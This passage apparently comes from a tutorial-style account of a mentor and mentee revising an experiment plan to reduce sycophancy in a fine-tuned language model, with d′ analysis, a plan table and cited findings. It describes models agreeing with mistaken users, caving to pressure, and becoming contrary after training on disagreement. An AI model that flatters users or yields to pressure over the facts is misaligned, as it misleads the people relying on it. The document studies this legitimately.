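Here z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Training lowered d′ from 1.39 to 0.78, so this measure also counts against the claim. If d′ had stayed at 1.39 while agreement with mistaken users fell to 30%, agreement with correct users would have been 81% and the gap would have grown to 51 points. The model would then have passed the mentee's threshold just by becoming less willing to agree, so the next plan has to require a rise in both the gap and d′.

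### The revised one-page plan

The main change is to the training data. Every example in the draft showed the assistant disagreeing, so the model could do well in training without checking whether the user was right. In the new version, the user is right in half of the examples, and the assistant confirms what they say.

| Part | Revised plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | On factual questions it can answer alone, the trained model is better at telling correct users from mistaken ones. |
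| Training | 250 conversations that correct a mistaken user and 250 that confirm a correct one, all equally polite. |
| Control condition | The same base model, fine-tuned on 500 polite conversations by the same writer, in which users offer no opinions about facts. |
| Test | 400 new questions, each asked with no opinion, with a correct user and with a mistaken user. Both users say "I think the answer is" and name one. The model has to state its own answer. |
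| Grader | A model from a different company than the one that writes the data. Two people label 50 answers from each fine-tuned copy to check it again. |
| Prediction | Agreement of 45% with mistaken users and 93% with correct ones, for a gap of 48 points. 55% chance of passing. |
| Registered threshold | A gap at least 10 points larger than the control copy's, and a higher d′. |
| If it passes | Produce the full 5,000 examples, half of each kind. |
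| If it falls just short | If the gap is 5 to 10 points larger and d′ is higher, test both copies on 800 more questions. |
| Otherwise | Stop, and write up the finding that training on disagreement alone made the model contrary. |
| Time | Six hours, including the control. |

Two details in the test row come from earlier findings. Gupta and colleagues found that an existing benchmark always named a specific answer in one kind of objection but only sometimes in the other. Naming one raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 points, so the mentee's two kinds of user have to speak in exactly the same way. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that user pressure pushes models towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. Answering "no" can make a model seem independent, so the test requires it to state its answer instead.

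Huang and Zhang's results also limit what the mentee can claim. On moral questions, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved models by about 40 points more when their own answers were inconsistent than when they were certain. The model can answer all of the mentee's questions, so passing would be weak evidence of how it behaves when it is unsure.

The 55% is the mentee's own estimate, lower than the 65% before the first run. The mentor asks what it is based on, and the mentee again points to Ma and colleagues, who also trained Llama 3.1 8B on both behaviours together. On the true-or-false claims, the trained model gave in to pressure 26.4 points less often and used evidence slightly more, but on algebra problems it gave in 11.1 points more often. The mentor writes down 40%, and the mentee starts the run that afternoon.
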